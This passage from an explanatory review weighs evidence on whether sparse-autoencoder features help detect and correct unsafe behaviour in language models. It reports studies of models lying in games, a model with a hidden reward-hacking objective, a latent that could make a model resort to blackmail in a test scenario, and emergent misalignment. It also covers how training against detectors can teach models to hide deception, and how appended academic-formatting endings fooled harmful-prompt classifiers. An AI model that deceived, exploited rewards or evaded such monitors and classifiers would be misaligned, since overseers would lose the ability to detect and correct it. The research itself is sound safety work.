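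Some of these side effects may come from the model's own associations. Opposition to abortion and opposition to immigration often occur together in political writing, so a model may well connect them. In a preliminary test, prompts that told Sonnet which views to express had side effects comparable to those of editing the latents. The method may also have contributed, because the researchers edited the activations for the question as well as the answer, which could have changed how the model understood the question. The results are somewhat noisy, since the researchers estimated each answer's probability from ten samples, and they cover only 29 of the millions of latents in the dictionary.

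Other edits have damaged a model's abilities at the strengths researchers wanted to use. For example, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) found in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* that editing a model to refuse harmful requests also lowered its scores on unrelated tests.

### Asking the model works better

A developer could also get a model to talk about the Golden Gate Bridge by prompting it. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAE edits with prompting, fine-tuning and several kinds of steering vector. It used 500 concepts from the published descriptions of SAE latents for each of two layers in Google's Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For each concept, the model had to answer ordinary instructions while including the concept in its reply.

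Another language model scored each reply 0, 1 or 2 on how well it included the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a reply that gets 0 on any of them scores 0, and a reply that gets 2, 1 and 1 scores 1.2. The researchers used five instructions to choose the best strength for each steering method and concept, then tested that strength on five others.

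They also tested how well most of the methods detect a concept in text. The second column below gives the probability that a text with the concept scores higher than one without it. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA | 0.615 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference of averages | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE latent, chosen by description | 0.165 | 0.695 |
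| SAE latent, chosen with labelled texts | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

ReFT-r1, the researchers' own method, trains a single direction to detect a concept and to steer towards it. The difference of averages had mostly failed for Templeton and colleagues, but with 72 examples of each kind instead of a handful, it beat SAE latents at both detection and steering.

A direction that detects a concept well evidently doesn't necessarily steer well. The linear probe was among the best detectors but among the worst steering vectors. Choosing latents with labelled texts greatly improved detection but slightly worsened steering. A likely reason is that a detector's direction tilts away from similar concepts, as an SAE's encoder rows do, whereas a steering vector has to match what the later layers respond to.

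The steering result is strong evidence against SAEs as a practical way to control a model, although the descriptions may be part of the problem. Wu and colleagues point out that automated descriptions often focus on particular words and miss more abstract concepts. If a latent for a certain kind of argument has the description "the word 'therefore'", a successful edit could still score low. Prompting is also hard for any method to beat, because developers trained these models to follow instructions.

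### Latents that read and latents that write

Arad and colleagues argue that SAEs did badly on AxBench largely because its researchers steered with the wrong latents. They distinguish *input* latents, which respond to patterns in the text, from *output* latents, which make the model write particular words. In Gemma 2, a latent in layer 8 is active on the word "primary". Turning it up a little had no visible effect, and turning it up a lot made the model repeat "school", as if it had just read "primary". A latent for hair in layer 22 worked much better. At a suitable strength, it made the model write a sensible sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

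To find output latents, researchers take the dot product of a latent's direction with the vector for every token in the vocabulary, and keep the 20 tokens with the highest results. They then turn the latent up strongly after the neutral words "In my experience," and measure how likely the model is to write one of these tokens. The result is the latent's *output score*, and computing it takes only one extra run of the model. In the earlier layers of Gemma 2, most latents had high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third of the layers it was the other way round. Few latents scored high on both.

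Keeping only latents with an output score of at least 0.1 brought SAEs close to the fine-tuning results on AxBench:

| Gemma 2 9B | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE latents, original AxBench result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE latents, repeated by Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Only latents with high output scores | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA, original AxBench result | 0.602 | 0.580 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, but some of it appeared before they removed any latents. At layer 31, repeating the test accounts for three-quarters of the gain. They suggest the difference comes from using different instructions or from inconsistent grading by the language model.

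Removing latents also removes their concepts from the average. In a random sample of latents, even a threshold of 0.01 excluded about 60%. The filtered score therefore covers only concepts that SAEs can steer well, while LoRA's score covers all 500. A developer who needs to edit one particular concept may find that its latent was excluded.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, reverse part of the AxBench result by starting from concepts that people had already labelled. They used posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". For each tag, they looked for latents that were active throughout posts with the tag and mostly inactive elsewhere. They kept the 50 best latent-tag pairs among latents with an output score above 0.001. They then clamped each latent at a range of strengths and chose the best strength by cross-validation.

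For several forums, this steered Gemma 2 9B about as well as LoRA had on AxBench. SAEs nearly caught up with prompting on the score for including the concept, but prompting still had a better overall score.

Better selection seems to explain much of the improvement. Even with their original automated descriptions, the selected latents steered better than random ones. Dropping the output score made only a modest difference, so most of the benefit of selection must have come from the close match with human tags. Jørgensen and Hansen also chose a separate strength for each latent, and they say AxBench used one strength for all. That probably explains little, since Wu and colleagues report choosing a strength for each concept in AxBench.

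The concepts were also easier. Prompting scored higher on the Stack Exchange tags than on the automated descriptions, and LoRA might have too, but Jørgensen and Hansen used LoRA's published score instead of running it on the new concepts. Their results support the claim that a well-chosen latent for a common topic can steer about as well as LoRA does on a harder set of concepts. This is narrower than the claim in their subtitle, that SAEs "can outperform simple baselines". They call steering "an exercise in *controlled* damage" and think the damage makes a steered model less useful in production.

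### Do interpretable latents steer better?

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 SAEs of five types on three small models. They scored each SAE for interpretability with SAEBench's automated test and for steering with the AxBench method. The rank correlation between the two scores was 0.30, so in a random pair of these SAEs, the more interpretable one is also better for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% if the scores were unrelated.

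They then selected latents by how much turning one up raises or lowers the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens. The selection does not depend on what the latent means. On Gemma 2 2B, the average steering score was 0.133 without selection, 0.233 with the output score and 0.328 with this method. On Gemma 2 9B, the scores were 0.142, 0.255 and 0.289. These gains may be somewhat too high, because the researchers tested several groups of latents from each SAE and kept the group that steered best.

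Interpretability had almost no correlation (−0.07) with how much an SAE gained from this selection. Wang and colleagues conclude that interpretability is at best irrelevant for the most effective latents, but this goes further than their data, which compare averages for whole dictionaries. Within a single dictionary, the most interpretable latents could still steer best. Jørgensen and Hansen's results suggest that a close match with a human label does help, though a developer can't rely on a good description alone.

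### Following the connections

An output score works best for latents that directly make the model write certain words. A latent in a middle layer may affect the answer only through latents in later layers. *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior* (Goel, Kauvar and Turner, 2026) gives an example of two latents that both seem to mean "green". Both are active on similar texts, including the question "What is the color of grass?", and both directly favour tokens for "green". Turning one down changed the model's answer to "Red", but turning the other down had no effect.

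The effects differed because the effective latent feeds into latents for naming colours in various languages, including one that makes the model write "green", while the other feeds into latents for the six-character colour codes used in web pages. This suggested that the second latent should matter when the model is asked for a colour code. When the researchers asked for the code for green, turning that latent down changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, which is blue.

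Goel and colleagues then assembled ten groups of three to five similar latents, in which only one latent per group affected the answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the latents in each group by how likely they were to have an effect. On a scale where 0 means the right latent always came first and 0.5 is what guessing would give, the results were:

| Information about each latent | Average rank of the right latent |
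|---|---|
| Texts that activate it | 0.457 |
| Texts and directly favoured tokens | 0.446 |
| Texts and connections to later latents | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Using the usual descriptions was hardly better than guessing, and adding information about connections helped only modestly. Ten groups is a small sample, and Goel and colleagues present the work as preliminary. Still, the same method identified the one "desperation" latent that could make Claude Haiku 4.5 resort to blackmail in a test scenario. That latent's connections suggested acting on desperation, while the other candidates seemed to concern only talking about it.

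Editing a single latent may also be too narrow, because a dictionary can split a concept into several latents, and turning up only the best-scoring one leaves out the rest. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that choosing latents only by their statistical association with a behaviour does not give the best results. Latents that point in nearly the same direction as a probe for the behaviour tend to steer about equally well, so adding these neighbours can help.

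### Can side effects be predicted?

Developers usually discover side effects by making an edit and testing the model on many inputs, which is slow when there are thousands of candidate latents. Duan tested whether simple measurements of a latent, made before any edit, could predict how cleanly it would steer the model. The study covered 300 latents in each of four models, from Pythia 70M to Llama 3.1 8B.

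Duan added each latent's direction to the activation at the last token of many texts and measured the edit's *stability* and *collateral*. Stability is how similar the change in next-token scores is across texts. Collateral is how many latents in a later layer change noticeably, relative to the size of the effect on the output.

The approximation behind attribution gives a reason to expect some predictability. A small edit of size α along direction d changes a later latent by roughly

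α × (g · d),

where g now describes how fast that latent changes. An edit therefore moves every later latent whose g is not at right angles to d. A latent whose direction has many close neighbours in the dictionary should, on average, disturb more of them.

In GPT-2 this crowding was the best single predictor of how many later latents moved, with a rank correlation of 0.47. In Llama the best predictor was how strongly the latent's direction acts on the next-token scores, with a correlation of 0.46. Combinations of measurements predicted better than any single one, and in all four models the combinations beat predictions based only on how often or how strongly a latent is active.

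Duan then used the predictions to choose latents left out of the fitting, and tested these on new texts. In GPT-2, the latents predicted to be clean had a stability of 0.61, compared with 0.54 for those predicted to be messy, and about 13% less collateral. In Llama, they had 26% less collateral but were not significantly more stable. In Pythia, only stability clearly improved, and in Gemma 2 2B, the only improvement was slightly less collateral. Developers could use this kind of screening to shorten a list of candidates, but they would have to work out the best predictors again for each model and dictionary.

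A low collateral score doesn't guarantee a harmless edit, because changing a few latents could matter more than changing many others. Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024), in *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, measure side effects in the text that a steered model writes. They use an SAE to see which features become more or less common in that text, learn how these changes depend on the steering vector, and then build a vector that increases the intended feature with as few other changes as possible. This vector no longer has to be one of the SAE's directions.

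Predictions may also be less reliable for stronger edits, since the formula for later latents holds only when α is small. When Duan doubled the size of the edits in GPT-2, the latents predicted to be clean were still more stable than the others, but they had less of an advantage in avoiding collateral.

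## Why is editing features expected to make frontier AI safer?

The argument that editing features will make frontier models safer has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Dangerous behaviour, such as deceiving users, depends on representations inside the model.
2. Developers who only test and train a model's outputs can miss these representations or merely mask them.
3. Dictionary learning can reveal them, even if nobody has named them in advance.
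4. Editing a feature changes the dangerous behaviour and little else.
5. Developers could therefore detect, diagnose and correct faults that other methods leave in place.

Premises 1 to 3 are enough to detect and diagnose a fault, and the developer can then retrain the model or decide not to release it. Correcting the fault by editing features also requires premise 4 and a stronger version of premise 1, because the representation has to cause the behaviour and not only accompany it, which is enough for detection.

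Supporters differ on how much editing matters. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote mostly about detection in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025). His long-run aim is a "brain scan" that would probably reveal a wide range of faults, including tendencies to lie or seek power. Developers would scan a model, use ordinary training methods to correct its faults, and scan it again to check the result. Amodei expected interpretability to diagnose problems reliably within 5 to 10 years, and said Anthropic's goal for 2027 was that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems".

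*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) also puts detection first. It argues that most of machine learning already works on controlling what models do, while interpretability is perhaps the only field that tries to understand how they do it. *On Optimism for Interpretability*, from the company Goodfire, goes further and argues that developers should be able to fix what they find. In February 2026 Goodfire proposed using interpretability to guide training, because developers currently find out what they have made only after training it.

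### Safety-relevant latents in Claude 3 Sonnet

Many of the concrete examples behind the argument come from Templeton and colleagues, who searched their dictionaries for latents related to possible harms. An appendix lists about 90 of them, with descriptions such as "Villainous plots to take over the world" and "Seeming benign but being dangerous underneath". Turning latents up, usually to about five times their normal maximum, had effects that matched their descriptions:

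| Latent | What activates it | Effect of turning it up |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe code | Security flaws in programs, and pictures of people getting past security measures | Sonnet wrote a program with a buffer overflow, a common security flaw |
| Backdoors | Discussions of hidden ways into software, and pictures of hidden cameras | Sonnet wrote a program with a backdoor and used the word "backdoor" in a variable name |
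| Sycophantic praise | Extravagant compliments | Sonnet called a user who claimed to have invented "Stop and smell the roses" an unmatched genius |
| Secrecy | Covert operations and keeping things quiet | Sonnet planned, in a scratchpad for its reasoning, to lie to the user |
| Hatred and slurs (at 20 times the maximum) | Abusive language | Sonnet alternated between racist abuse and condemning itself for it |

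Other latents concerned biological weapons, AI that improves itself, and biding one's time while hiding one's strength. Templeton and colleagues warn against inferring much from the list, because a model trained on many stories about betrayal, flattery and killer robots will represent all of these. They write that they have not shown any feature to be useful for safety, only that many seem plausibly useful. They think it is more important to learn when these latents become active, for example during a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards).

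### Representing a lie is not lying

Premise 1 is trivially true in one sense, since a model computes every output from its activations. The premise helps developers only if something in the activations distinguishes deceiving a user from, for example, summarizing a novel about a con artist.

There is some evidence of such a difference. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) compared a model's activations under instructions to answer truthfully and under instructions to deceive. A small set of latents was strongly active under one kind of instruction and almost inactive under the other. But because the instructions differed, these latents may represent being told to lie. If so, they would not help a developer catch a model that lies without being told to.

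A model can also use a representation of harm to behave well. When Sonnet refused to tell a user how to make methamphetamine, the latent with the highest attribution for the word "cannot" was one for harmful content, such as drugs, violence and abuse. Asking Sonnet about itself activated a latent for self-aware AI that threatens humanity, but Templeton and colleagues point out that Sonnet may use such a latent to explain that it is harmless.

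Sharkey and colleagues reply that a detector doesn't have to separate recognizing deception from causing it. A detector that flags both will still catch the second, though it will also raise false alarms. Suppose one reply in 10,000 is deceptive and one in 100 discusses deception innocently. The detector would then raise about 100 false alarms for every real one, which may be acceptable if another model can check the flagged replies. Editing doesn't allow this second check, because ablating the latent would change all of these replies.

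The opposite failure, in which a model lies while latents labelled "deception" stay inactive, is worse for detection. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) had 38 models play a game where each secretly led one party and could gain by denying it. All 38 lied at least once. In dictionaries from Gemma Scope, a latent for secrecy was reliably active during the lies, but latents labelled "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" were mostly inactive. Turning down deception latents in Llama 3.3 70B did not stop the lies.

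This preliminary study had only 2 to 30 trials per model, and bluffing is part of such games, so it is weak evidence about how models deceive their users. But it suggests that a model can deceive someone without using the latents that are active on texts about deception.

One solution is to choose latents by their effects. *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026) used prompts that involved a secret key and counted a response as deceptive if it did not reveal the key. The study moved one latent at a time up or down by five times its original value, and found 112 "deception features" for which this changed whether the response revealed the key. All of them can affect the behaviour, but some could represent secrecy in general or obedience to instructions rather than deception. A change that large might also alter a response by disrupting the model.

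### What tests of behaviour can miss

Amodei compares testing a model for deception by talking to it with asking people whether they are terrorists. The answers may be informative, but nobody should rely on them. Sharkey and colleagues say a model may also underperform on purpose, exploit its knowledge of its situation, or give dishonest answers that match the user's beliefs. They also cite evidence that fine-tuning mostly makes shallow changes to a model. Further fine-tuning can easily undo a model's training to refuse harmful requests, which suggests the training masked the harmful abilities without removing them.

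Developers can currently discover a jailbreak only by trying it. Amodei thinks that looking inside models might let developers block jailbreaks systematically and work out what dangerous knowledge a model has.

Goodfire's example is the version of ChatGPT that flattered its users. Before its release, OpenAI's expert testers had noticed that the model's behaviour felt "off". Goodfire argues that with better tools they might have traced this to a specific change and its cause. The example supports using such tools to diagnose problems more than to detect them, because the testers had already noticed something wrong through ordinary testing.

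Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, agrees that behavioural tests have deep flaws. But in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (May 2025), he calls the argument an "isolated demand for rigor", because interpretability has equally fundamental problems. Developers can also improve behavioural tests by reading a model's written reasoning, editing it so that the model appears to have concluded it isn't being tested, or questioning many copies of the model separately and looking for inconsistencies.

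A commenter on Nanda's post gives a reason to trust activations more than outputs. Companies train their models heavily to sound friendly, so a model's outputs may be a poor guide to what it represents internally. This training has put less pressure on its activations. That advantage would shrink if developers also trained models to have reassuring activations.

### Faults that nobody has named

With dictionary learning, researchers don't have to guess in advance how a model represents something. Templeton and colleagues illustrate this with Othello-GPT, a model trained on moves from the board game Othello. It represents whether the piece on each square belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, but researchers at first assumed it would represent whether the piece was black or white. Dictionary learning would not have depended on that assumption, although it might still have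 missed the correct representation. Templeton and colleagues also cite a report that sparse autoencoders found only 9 of Othello-GPT's 180 board features.

Developers still have to choose what text to train the dictionary on. Sharkey and colleagues report that dictionaries trained on general text usually lack good latents for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chats have them. To find an unknown fault, a developer therefore needs some idea of what situations it occurs in.

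Someone also has to notice the relevant latent. Sonnet's largest dictionary had millions of latents, and Templeton and colleagues mostly searched it with prompts about dangers they already had in mind, which still requires some guessing about what to look for. The latent for internal conflicts is a better example of discovery, because they found it by looking at which latents were active when Sonnet gave a false answer.

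A dictionary would be more useful if it also worked in situations unlike its training data. Templeton and colleagues trained their dictionaries only on text, yet many latents were also active on relevant images. Their latent for unsafe code was active both on discussions of security flaws and on programs that contained them. If other latents behave the same way, training a dictionary on texts that discuss a danger might be enough to detect real cases of it. The lying game is a counterexample, since latents for discussions of deception were mostly inactive during the lies.

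### From finding a fault to editing it

Developers can edit a latent to test a diagnosis as well as to correct a fault, and a test doesn't require as precise an edit. If a developer suspects that a latent contributes to a false answer, they can change the latent to see whether the answer depends on it, even if the edit is too crude to use in a product.

For example, Sonnet falsely claimed to have forgotten a word. When Templeton and colleagues set the internal-conflict latent to twice its maximum just before the answer, the answer included the word and a statement that Sonnet couldn't forget information. Turning up a latent for openness and honesty also produced an accurate answer. Both edits show that these latents can affect the claim. They are weaker evidence that such edits would remedy dishonesty, because the researchers had chosen a prompt that reliably produced a false answer. A developer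 might also have expected to make the model more honest by turning the conflict latent down, whereas the edit that worked turned it up.

Premise 4 requires edits to be precise, but many edits have side effects at useful strengths. An edit that works in testing may also fail in a new situation if the deception there relies on latents that the developer didn't edit, for example because of absorption.

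Sharkey and colleagues suggest that precise edits may be hard because pieces of knowledge and abilities could be parts of large, overlapping mechanisms, so that no edit could remove one without affecting others. Dictionary learning finds which latents are active, but the model's weights carry out the computation. When they wrote their review, methods that removed knowledge by editing activations were not yet competitive. They expect better decompositions to allow more precise edits, perhaps by changing a whole mechanism at once.

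Someone with access to a model's activations can also use the same kinds of edit to weaken its safeguards.

### Showing that a fault is absent

A developer learns something by finding a dangerous feature, even in an incomplete dictionary, but learns much less by finding none. Sharkey and colleagues describe an ambitious goal called *enumerative safety*, which is to list every component of a model, check that none relates to biological weapons, and conclude that the model probably can't help anyone make them. Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. If so, the 12 million live latents in Sonnet's largest dictionary cover at most about 1% of them.

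Nanda asks whether researchers would have to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model to rule out deception. One commenter suggests running only the part that researchers understand, so that anything hidden in the rest has no effect. Another replies that no explanation so far accounts for more than 20–50% of even the tiny parts of models it covers. Running only the understood part would also make the model less capable, as happened when OpenAI ran GPT-4 on a reconstruction of one layer's activations. Nanda adds that a reconstruction could still carry hidden information in the exact values of its latents.

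Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, and Laura Hiscott make a broader objection in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They compare AI models to the weather, which meteorologists don't predict by following every molecule. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, and an explanation short enough for a person to understand has to leave out almost everything. It will tend to leave out unusual cases, where the risks often are.

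This is a strong objection to using interpretability to certify that a model is safe. It is a weaker objection to using interpretability to look for particular faults, because a developer can find one dangerous feature without understanding the rest of the model. Nanda therefore recommends interpretability as one of several imperfect safeguards. It is most valuable if it tends to catch faults that the others miss.

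### Learning to hide

If developers train a model to keep a deception feature inactive, the model may stop deceiving people, or it may start representing deception in another way. *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* (February 2026) describes this risk. Some researchers call this kind of training the "Most Forbidden Technique".

Suppose a deception detector takes the dot product of each activation with a direction d, and training penalizes high values. The penalty falls if the model stops deceiving, or if it moves its representation of deception to a direction at right angles to d, where the dot product is zero. Later layers can learn to use the new direction, so the model continues to deceive and the detector no longer works.

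Clamping a feature in a finished model doesn't create this problem, because the weights no longer change, so the model can't adapt to the clamp. It could arise if developers trained the model further with the clamp in place.

Amodei thinks developers should be very hesitant to train production models on features. Training methods should work like practice questions and interpretability like a hidden exam. The exam is informative only if nobody has trained the model on it, and even using it to decide what to change in training gradually makes it less informative. This makes the comparison with a doctor less reassuring, because developers who keep retraining a model until its scan looks clean may end up with one that passes the scan without being safe.

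Goodfire's proposal instead splits the changes that training would make to the model into meaningful parts and lets developers choose which to apply. *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* leaves open whether this avoids the problem.

Nanda defends research on such methods in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (February 2026), but is unsure whether using them on frontier models would do more good than harm. All training optimizes an imperfect measure of what developers want, and Nanda sees "no fundamental reason behaviour should be fine and internals should be forbidden". That is a good argument for experiments, but developers who train on every signal they can read will have no independent signal left for checking the result.

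Experiments with probes have had mixed results. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports a study in which some types of probe became highly vulnerable when a model was under pressure to evade them, while others remained robust. In another study, a probe failed after training that had never penalized its readings. A signal can therefore become unreadable even if it is left out of training.

### Do developers need a dictionary?

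For a danger that developers can already name, a probe may do as well with far fewer resources. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes", which are simple and boring but work. *The Truth Was Never Gone* cites probes that detected strategic deception with scores of 0.96 to 0.999, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) compared classifiers using Gemma 2 27B's raw activations with classifiers using SAE latents from one layer. The latents usually performed equally well or slightly worse. The main exception was a setting that mixed deception with other safety-related signals, where the latents helped some of the classifiers.

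However, a high score doesn't show what a probe detects. Suppose researchers train a probe on ordinary questions, where the model is expected to give the true answer. The probe could be tracking either the true answer or the expected one, because they are always the same. If researchers later instruct the model to say that Lyon is the capital of France, the expected answer is no longer true, but the probe may still treat "Lyon" as true. *The Truth Was Never Gone* cites a score of 0.374 for prompted deception, which is worse than guessing. Probes can therefore have much the same naming problem as latents, even though researchers choose a probe's label before training it.

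Sceptics doubted the wider programme before most of these results. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023) argued that most interpretability research wasn't aimed at being useful. Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that over a decade of work has produced almost no practical returns, and note that sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple method at detecting harmful intent. Nanda's *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (December 2025) describes how DeepMind's interpretability team gave up its goal of fully reverse-engineering models and turned to safety problems on which it can measure progress.

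Hendrycks and Hiscott favour another way of editing representations, called *representation engineering*. It looks for patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to high-level properties, such as honesty, and then strengthens or suppresses them. They report using it to make models more honest, more resistant to attack and less knowledgeable about dangerous subjects. They accept much of premise 1 and the aim of correcting faults from the inside, but doubt that developers need to split a model into millions of small parts first. Hendrycks and Hiscott are probably right about faults that a developer can name and collect examples of. A dictionary has a clearer advantage for faults that nobody has thought of.

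## Have features helped developers find and explain unsafe behaviour?

To test whether features can reveal an unidentified fault, researchers can train a fault into a model and ask people who know nothing about it to investigate. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They gave a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku the secret aim of getting high scores from the *reward model*, a separate network that grades a model's answers during training.

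### The auditing game

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model acquired this aim. The researchers first trained it on made-up documents about a paper, supposedly from the University of Oxford, that listed 52 biases shared by all reward models. According to the documents, reward models give higher scores to recipes that include chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. The researchers then trained the model to exploit 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so.

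Four teams then investigated the model. Three had its weights and training data, and all three worked out its aim, using methods that included SAE latents, attempts to provoke odd behaviour, and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only send the model prompts, and it failed. The game shows that investigators with enough access can find a hidden objective, but not how much the SAE latents contributed, because the successful teams could also search the data.

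Anthropic later repeated the audit with AI agents in place of human teams. The agents could succeed with a dictionary trained on the same text as the model, including the fake documents, but failed when the dictionary's training text left those documents out. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that a dictionary may therefore mainly be a complicated way to search the training data for incriminating text. It might also miss an idea that appears rarely in its training text, or one that the model has pieced together from many documents.

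### Before and after harmful training

OpenAI researchers used a dictionary to explain a fault they already knew about, called *emergent misalignment*. When developers fine-tune a model on one narrow kind of bad answer, such as wrong health advice, it can start to behave badly on unrelated subjects. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), they fine-tuned GPT-4o this way and looked for the latents responsible. They listed the latents whose activations differed most before and after fine-tuning, steered the model with each one, and had another model grade its answers.

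"Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment" named one of the most influential latents "toxic persona" because it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Turning it up made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and turning it down made a misaligned, fine-tuned version give fewer of them. Together, these results are good evidence that the latent contributes to the behaviour. They also suggest that fine-tuning caused the misalignment by strengthening a type of character the model had already learned from its training text.

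This method needs two closely related models, only one of which has the fault. It can also miss the most important latents, since the ones that change most need not be the ones that cause the behaviour. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, avoid both problems by using attribution on a single model. They take a prompt that sometimes leads to a bad answer and sometimes to a good one, and ask which latents made the bad answer more likely. For each latent and each token of the prompt, they compute

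δ = −(g · d) × ((x − x̄) · d),

where x̄ is the average activation over many prompts and g now describes how fast the loss on the answer rises. A high loss means that the model finds the answer improbable. Suppose the activation reads 5 along d, compared with an average of 1, and g · d is −0.2. Then δ is 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, so moving the reading back to its average should raise the loss on the bad answer by about 0.8. If δ for the good answer is 0.1, the difference is 0.7. The researchers average this difference over tokens, prompts and pairs of answers, then rank the latents by it.

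To study a model fine-tuned on inaccurate health information, the researchers used 35 pairs of answers and a dictionary that typically has 2 million latents. Many of the top latents pointed towards tokens such as "murdering", "fraudulent" and "immoral". With so many latents and so few pairs, some would rank high by chance, so the researchers checked the top 100 by steering the model with them. Compared with the 100 latents whose activations had changed most, more of these could increase or reduce misalignment, and their average effect was larger.

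The researchers repeated the analysis with 148 pairs of answers from a model that sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't have. The same latent ranked first in both studies. Turning it up in a model without these faults increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%, the largest effects among the latents tested. It is most active on long political arguments, but turning it up makes a model write aggressive and incendiary text, so they called it "provocative". A developer who saw only the texts that activate it would probably have labelled it political and overlooked it.

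Attribution therefore seems to find influential latents more reliably than comparing two models does, at least for behaviours that someone can already recognize and grade. But the latents it finds may explain little about the behaviour. For example, it isn't obvious why a latent for heated rhetoric would make a model agree too readily with its users.

### A catalogue of 1,758 features

Developers could also label the latents for dangerous subjects in advance, so the labels are ready when something goes wrong. *Safe-SAIL* (Weng, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,758 latents related to pornography, politics, violence and terror in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open-weight model.

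To find candidate latents, the researchers used 10,000 pairs of queries, each containing a query that involved a concept and a close rewrite without it. They kept latents that were active on enough of the queries with the concept and on few of the rewrites. Language models then described the latents and tested the descriptions by predicting activations for whole segments of text, which was 55% cheaper than predicting them for every token.

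They also compared dictionaries that differed in how many latents could be active per token. These are their results for the MLP output of one middle layer:

| Active latents per token | Reconstruction error | Safety-related latents |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.0346 | 366 |
| 200 | 0.0191 | 1,160 |
| 500 | 0.0125 | 775 |
| 1,000 | 0.0061 | 264 |
| 2,000 | 0.0004 | 0 |

The dictionary with the lowest reconstruction error was useless for the catalogue, so a developer who chose by that measure would have chosen the worst one. An activation at this point in the model has 2,048 numbers, so if a dictionary can use 2,000 latents at once, they hardly need to be meaningful to rebuild it.

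The descriptions are fairly imprecise. Weng and colleagues tried three models as describers, and with the best one, the average correlation between predicted and actual activations was 0.33, which accounts for only about 11% of the variation. The four subjects are also easy to name and collect examples of, so a simple probe is a strong alternative.

### Probes usually win when the danger has a name

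In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team found that classifiers limited to a few latents were noticeably worse than an ordinary linear probe at detecting harmful intent in kinds of prompt that were not in the training data. The probe was almost perfect, even on those prompts. The team had expected the latent-based classifiers to hold up better on unfamiliar text, because if latents correspond to real concepts, a classifier that uses them should rely less on accidents of its training examples.

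Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested the idea more broadly in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), using 113 datasets and including conditions where meaningful latents ought to help, such as few training examples, wrong labels, or test data unlike the training data. Latents did better than ordinary methods on some datasets, but adding them to a set of those methods brought no consistent improvement. This is stronger evidence against using latents than the result for harmful intent, because it covers many concepts and many of the conditions in which supporters expected an advantage.

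Anthropic's results were mixed. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained classifiers to separate harmful prompts about biological weapons from harmless ones, using dictionaries trained with extra biology text. With a million-latent dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, classifiers using latents did best on AI-written prompts, but those using raw activations did slightly better on human-written ones. On one set of prompts translated into other languages and encodings, the latent classifiers scored 0.96 and the raw-activation classifiers 0.90. The human-written prompts are probably closer to what a deployed classifier would face, but an attacker might well disguise a request by translating or encoding it, so the latents' advantage on such prompts could be useful.

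The researchers found that a classifier using only the reconstruction error did about as well as the others, which casts doubt on what the dictionary adds. They suggest that shrinkage leaves a faint copy of every feature in the error. Whatever the reason, the latents failed to capture a lot of information about dangerous biology.

### When nobody knows what to look for

The bioweapon classifiers also show how a dictionary can reveal an unexpected problem. Bricken, Marcus and colleagues examined which latents their classifier relied on and found one that counted strongly towards "harmless" and was active on instructions for formatting academic work, such as a request for 2,000 words with italic headings. Prompts with such instructions happened to be mostly harmless in the AI-written training data.

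An attacker could exploit this weakness. The researchers added each of three academic-sounding endings to 300 harmful prompts, making 900 attacks. The classifiers had rated the original prompts harmful with high confidence, but they rated almost all of the altered prompts harmless. The attack also worked on the classifier trained on raw activations, even though the researchers had used a latent to find the weakness. When they searched for a weakness using the raw activations instead, they found endings that thanked the reader for their help, which had far less effect.

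Nobody had labelled prompts for academic formatting, so nobody would have trained a probe to detect it. But Kantamneni and colleagues found that simpler methods could also uncover accidental patterns in datasets, so the dictionary's advantage may be convenience as much as what it can find.

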